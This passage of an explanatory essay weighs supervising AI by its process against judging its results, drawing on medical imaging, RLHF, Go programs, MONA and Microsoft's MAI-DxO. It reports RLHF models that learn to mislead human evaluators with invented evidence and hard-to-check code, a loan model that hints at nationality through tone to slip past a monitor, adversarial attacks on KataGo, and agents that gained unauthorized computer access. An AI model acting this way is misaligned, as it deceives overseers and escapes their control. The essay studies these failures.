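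The radiologists always did the heat-map readings last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The errors were also artificial. If the team changed only the ratings, the heat maps still reflected the network's original ratings, and the mismatch could have alerted the radiologists. A network that made the error itself might produce a heat map that supported it.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* cites another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. It rose to 88.5% when heat maps were added, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

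Written reasoning has produced more promising but still ambiguous results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats. The table compares their accuracy with that of the radiologists working alone, and shows how often they followed GPT-4 when both its diagnosis and its explanation were wrong:

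| What GPT-4 provided | Gain in accuracy | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning and a diagnosis | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps doctors identify and correct errors. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice as often as those who saw little or no explanation. Some of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain answer.

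The advantage remained after the team adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. It was no longer significant when they kept only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, although this also removed the cases where the format made the biggest difference. The results support showing radiologists the reasoning, but they are weak evidence that the reasoning makes wrong answers easier to catch.

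### Training for approval

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model trained on people's judgments of answers, so the outcome that training optimizes is reviewers' approval. A model can gain more approval by being right more often or by making its mistakes more convincing.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, started with two small models trained to imitate human answers. One answered questions about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. For the question-answering model, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers.

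In a pilot, people had judged programs by running an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

They then had 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students experienced in Python judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators didn't know which version of a model they were judging. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer, using only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF:

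| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models gave hardly any more correct answers, yet people approved more of their answers. For the programming model, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and tried slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

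After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and argued consistently for a wrong choice, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions after RLHF. Evaluators could often find the faulty function in the original model's programs, but with the RLHF model's programs they had to rely on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the RLHF model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

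The experiment supports the idea that familiar steps help reviewers, because the original programs imitated human ones and their errors were easier to find. But it doesn't show that all outcome training makes errors more convincing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

Process supervision can have the same weakness if human approval decides which steps are good. The effect Wen and colleagues found could be smaller with more time or more capable reviewers, but their study did not test this. Developers may also miss this effect, since they have the same human limits as reviewers and might judge the new model by reading a few of its answers.

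### Go programs with hidden flaws

Measuring true results avoids the problem of convincing wrong answers, but it reveals only errors that occur in the cases tested. In Go, results are exact and plentiful, yet they did not reveal a serious flaw in programs that play far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for flaws in KataGo by training another program to beat it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns mainly by playing against itself. The attacker instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so it was not trained to imitate KataGo's play.

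Their first attacker beat a version of KataGo that played without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. The team blocked this tactic with a simple rule and trained another attacker, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

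The ring attack beat KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which is more than enough to beat the best human players. More search made the flaw harder to exploit, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million simulations per move, which can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker loses to human amateurs at Go. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used the strategy against several other leading programs.

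KataGo had been available since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before, because KataGo's usual opponents did not steer games toward it. If a program plays 1,000 games against ordinary opponents without a disastrous blunder, a tester can be 95% confident that it makes one in fewer than about 0.3% of such games. That limit does not apply to games against an opponent who steers every game toward the same weakness.

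Patients don't try to fool an image reader, so a flaw like this would probably cause errors less often in a hospital than in a game against a determined opponent. A new scanner or an unusual group of patients could still expose it. Tests of final results have, for similar reasons, missed flawed reasoning behind correct answers and X-ray models that recognized the hospital.

KataGo's flaw is also a blind spot that people don't share. Novices can easily learn to defend against the ring attack, so a human reviewer could notice the danger if they looked at the right position. But it is harder to know which positions to check when the program is confident and almost always right.

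The flaw has been hard to repair. KataGo's developers began to start a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then lost all 50 test games against a newer version of KataGo that used only 32 simulations per move. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense again after KataGo had practiced more, along with two others. One was nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the original type was to blame. New attackers beat all three, even when the defending program ran 65,536 simulations per move:

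| Defense | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

All of these attacks used variants of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version at 512 simulations per move, but was less effective when KataGo searched more deeply. *ResTNet* (2024), which combines the two types of network, made ring attacks succeed significantly less often, but Tseng and colleagues report that such a hybrid is still vulnerable.

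Since changing the network didn't remove the flaw, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that only faces opponents that play as it does may never encounter positions that expose its mistakes. Training against more varied opponents might help. Defending against any one known attack takes relatively little computing power. In their nine rounds of training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

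## Arguments over requiring expert-like procedures when stakes are high

KataGo's developers knew exactly what counted as winning, but the program still had a serious flaw that nobody noticed for years. Some researchers argue that when a single error can do irreversible harm, people should understand how a system reaches its results, even when its results are good. Others reply that this requirement would rule out the most accurate systems and lead to deaths.

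### Ought's case for supervising the process

Ought's argument for judging steps instead of results rests on three claims:

1. The results of many important decisions arrive too late to train on, or never arrive.
2. When developers can measure results, the measure only stands in for what people want. A capable enough system will find ways to raise it that they don't want.
3. A system built from parts that people understand avoids both problems, because people can judge each part by how well it does its own job.

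Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it, not because they had seen many similar telescopes succeed. Ought wants AI systems to earn trust in the same way. To advise someone on iron supplements, for example, a system could search for studies, discard irrelevant or badly designed ones, and summarize the rest. A reader could check each step without waiting to see whether the advice worked.

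The first claim fits a forecast of a vaccine's effects over 30 years better than it fits an X-ray. In the invented case of the former smoker, the biopsy result came in time to train the next model. The claim also creates a problem for Ought's own proposal, because if results never arrive, expert approval alone can't confirm that a process works.

The second claim also applies to judged steps, because a system can learn to exploit a grader's approval, as Wen and colleagues' models did. Judging steps helps only if bad steps are easier to recognize than bad results.

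In a reply to the essay, Ivan Vendrov questioned the third claim, doubting that a complex process is easier to reason about than a stated objective. Vendrov expected to predict the failures of a system trained for a known goal better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. It is probably also easier to search automatically for inputs that make the trained system fail. People might therefore do better to spend their limited time specifying the goal.

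The Go program KataGo gives each side some support. Knowing that its goal was to win did not help people predict that it would lose to the ring attack, but an automated search did find the flaw.

Judging a plan's steps separately can also miss harm that comes from their combination, so someone has to judge the whole plan too. Suppose a system recommends 20 tests for a healthy patient, one at a time, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A grader could reasonably approve every test, since each might rule out a serious disease. But if the false alarms are independent, the patient has a 64% chance of at least one, which could lead to a needless operation.

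A system built from understandable parts may not stay understandable. Ought expects "strong pressure" to tune every part for the final metric, which almost always improves that metric but leaves the parts without clear roles. This has already happened in computer vision and language processing, where end-to-end systems replaced more structured ones.

Ought hopes that process-based systems could resist pressure to optimize for outcomes by having one part review proposed changes and reject any that make another part's role less clear. But the people running the system would have to accept worse scores to keep that rule.

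The pressure may be weaker in some fields. Developers can save money by using the same part in many products. Transpara Risk, which combines scores that are each meaningful on their own, also outperformed the end-to-end model Mirai at predicting interval cancers.

### Understandable models or well-tested ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for *interpretable models*, whose form is restricted so that people can follow how they work. A short list of rules is one example. Rudin objects to the common alternative of using a model nobody understands, a *black box*, and adding a second model to explain it. The second model can't match the black box in every case, because if it did, it could replace the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, users don't know which explanations belong to the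 other 10%.

COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, requires more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin reports that three rules using only age and number of past crimes are equally accurate. Requiring more information also creates more chances for error. If staff mistype 1% of entries, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

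Interpretable models need not imitate experts. An algorithm found the three rules by looking for patterns in data, so the model was trained on outcomes but restricted in form. Rudin requires that people be able to see how the model actually works, whether or not an expert would work that way.

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring this in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilizes mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons once preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed they were wrong.

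London argues that careful testing matters more than an explanation. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the models' errors. The mastectomy example also counts against relying on an approved process, because surgeons could follow and accept every step of the reasoning behind the operation.

Rudin and London disagree mainly about whether requiring interpretability reduces accuracy. Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth, and reports never having encountered a high-stakes application that needed a black box. London thinks the most powerful methods often gain accuracy by giving up explanations. Requiring interpretable models would therefore do patients little harm on Rudin's view, but on London's it would cause wrong diagnoses that a better system would have avoided.

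The answer probably depends on the task. Rudin's best evidence comes from data such as age and past crimes, where each item means something by itself, unlike the pixels of an X-ray. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains with images, but thinks developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. But in OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment, making solutions easier to check also made them somewhat less accurate.

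However, a model's accuracy in testing can hide a dangerous flaw. Researchers found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. An ordinary test would have confirmed the prediction, because the test patients got the same treatment. But a hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home might have sent away some of the patients who most needed care.

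The researchers chose a less accurate but transparent model, in which they could correct the weight on asthma. Applying London's standard could also have revealed the problem, but only through a test of the decisions the hospital meant to make. Such a test could harm patients, and that is a good reason to want a model that doctors can inspect beforehand.

Later authors have disagreed about whether an approximate explanation is better than none. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and colleagues distinguish interpretable models from explained black boxes much as Rudin does. They argue that requiring explanations for black boxes in health care has fewer benefits and more drawbacks than many people assume. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand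 a system, justify their decisions and make fewer errors when using it.

Experiments on this have had mixed results. Explanations did not protect the hospital clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study from biased predictions, although heat maps seemed to help radiologists in another study. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

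### MONA: approval before the result

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to let a system find its own steps without rewarding plans that people don't understand. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system at step *i* of a task with *n* steps learns to maximize the expected value of

*r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*ₙ

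where each *r* is the reward for one step. With MONA, it maximizes only

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

where *A*ᵢ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what happens next. If an early step sets up a trick that pays off later, the payoff doesn't reinforce the early step.

The team at Google DeepMind tested this on invented loan applications. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first summarized an application, and a monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the summary. It earned 1 point if the decision matched the label and lost 1 if it didn't.

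The researchers had deliberately biased the labels so that the "correct" decision was to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. Whether income exceeded expenses predicted the label only 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore score at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

Both training methods used the same rewards, including the monitor's score for the summary. The only difference was that MONA didn't let the reward for the decision influence how the model learned to write summaries. The MONA model scored about 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher, although the monitor almost never objected to its summaries.

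The second model had learned to hint at nationality through its tone. One applicant was a teacher whose income exceeded her expenses by $355 a year. The model's summary praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the application listed her as Welsh, but warned that her "extremely low margin needs careful consideration" when it listed her as English. Changing only the nationality on the applications greatly reduced this model's score but did not affect the MONA model's.

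Process supervision alone did not prevent the trick, since the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning also had its first step judged. A person who read one summary and the decision that followed might have approved both. The researchers could see the pattern only when they compared summaries for applicants of different nationalities.

The source of the overseer's judgment also matters. When the researchers approved summaries based on the decisions a fixed copy of the model then made, the model again learned to hint at nationality. Step labels like Math-Shepherd's, which depend on whether later attempts reach the right answer, could cause the same problem.

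MONA can do better than imitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if an overseer correctly forecasts the reward an expert would earn after each possible step, a system that always takes the step with the highest total of immediate and forecast reward does at least as well as the expert. Suppose a doctor usually starts with an X-ray and reaches the right diagnosis 70% of the time, but can tell when asked that starting with a CT scan would raise this to 80%. Imitation would teach a system to start with the X-ray, while MONA would teach it to start with the CT scan.

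MONA's drawback is that it gives up good strategies that people can't foresee. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, its 37th move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to approve it. In medicine, MONA might likewise discourage a model from using a real sign of disease that radiologists don't yet recognize.

MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as persuading the overseer that a bad step is good. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it for the systems of the time because they thought the systems were too weak and the stakes too low to need it. They suggested a possible exception for cases where developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

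### MAI-DxO: a panel of simulated doctors

Microsoft's MAI-DxO adds an expert-like procedure to a model that has already finished training. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe how a single language model plays five doctors:

- one keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses;
- one picks the tests that would best distinguish between them;
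- one argues against the leading diagnosis;
- one looks for cheaper tests that would give the same information;
- one checks the others' work for mistakes.

After a discussion, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

The team tried it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started with a few sentences about the patient and had to request everything else from another language model, which had the full case and made up plausible results for tests that the journal didn't mention. A third model judged the diagnosis, using criteria that physicians had written. Most of the tests used OpenAI's model o3:

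| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 as a panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 21 general physicians, on 56 of the cases | 19.9% | $2,963 |

The physicians could not look anything up, which made the comparison harder for them.

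One panel that ran on o3 without a budget cost much less than o3 alone, but its gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. In one case, the patient had drunk hand sanitizer in the hospital. Working alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

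The panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies and helped weaker models most. Imposing a procedure may therefore add less accuracy as models improve.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that it diagnosed 83% of the 304 journal cases correctly. General physicians got 22% right without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from US emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. 박 also cites TechCrunch's criticism that specialists or teams of doctors would normally handle cases as hard as the journal's.

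These results provide little evidence about how to train a model, because the experiment didn't compare imitation with outcome training. Microsoft's developers wrote the panel's procedure as instructions and did not change the model's weights. The experiment does show that developers can add an expert-like procedure without collecting expert traces. But even without the panel, o3 was far more accurate than the physicians, so most of the system's ability came from the model's earlier training.

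The results also don't show that the system is safe to use on patients. None of the patients in the 2025 test were healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the newer study was also a simulation and did not establish how patients would fare. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

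Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* says that designing the system to work with any model makes it easier to audit. A doctor could read the panel's discussion, but the 2025 experiments measured accuracy and cost. They did not test whether the discussion reflected how the system reached its diagnoses or helped doctors catch wrong ones.

### What the law asks of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. The Act does not require a system to work the way an expert would. The oversight duty was originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by up to a year. Under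 either timetable, the duty does not yet bind the makers of AI image readers as of December 2026.

The duty may be hard to fulfill. Even very experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions in the experiments on automation bias. Telling reviewers to stay alert also doesn't give them the information they need to spot a mistake.

The ability to inspect a system also matters after something has gone wrong. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that AI systems that people can't monitor undermine accountability, and that developers must not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder for people to scrutinize. They begin with incidents from 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to OpenAI's own computers and those of the AI company Hugging Face.

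This concern applies to medicine even if a system meets London's standard. A clinical trial can measure how often an image-reading system misses cancer, but a patient's family can't learn from it why the system missed that patient's cancer. They could learn this from an expert-like explanation only if it described the reasoning that produced the system's answer.
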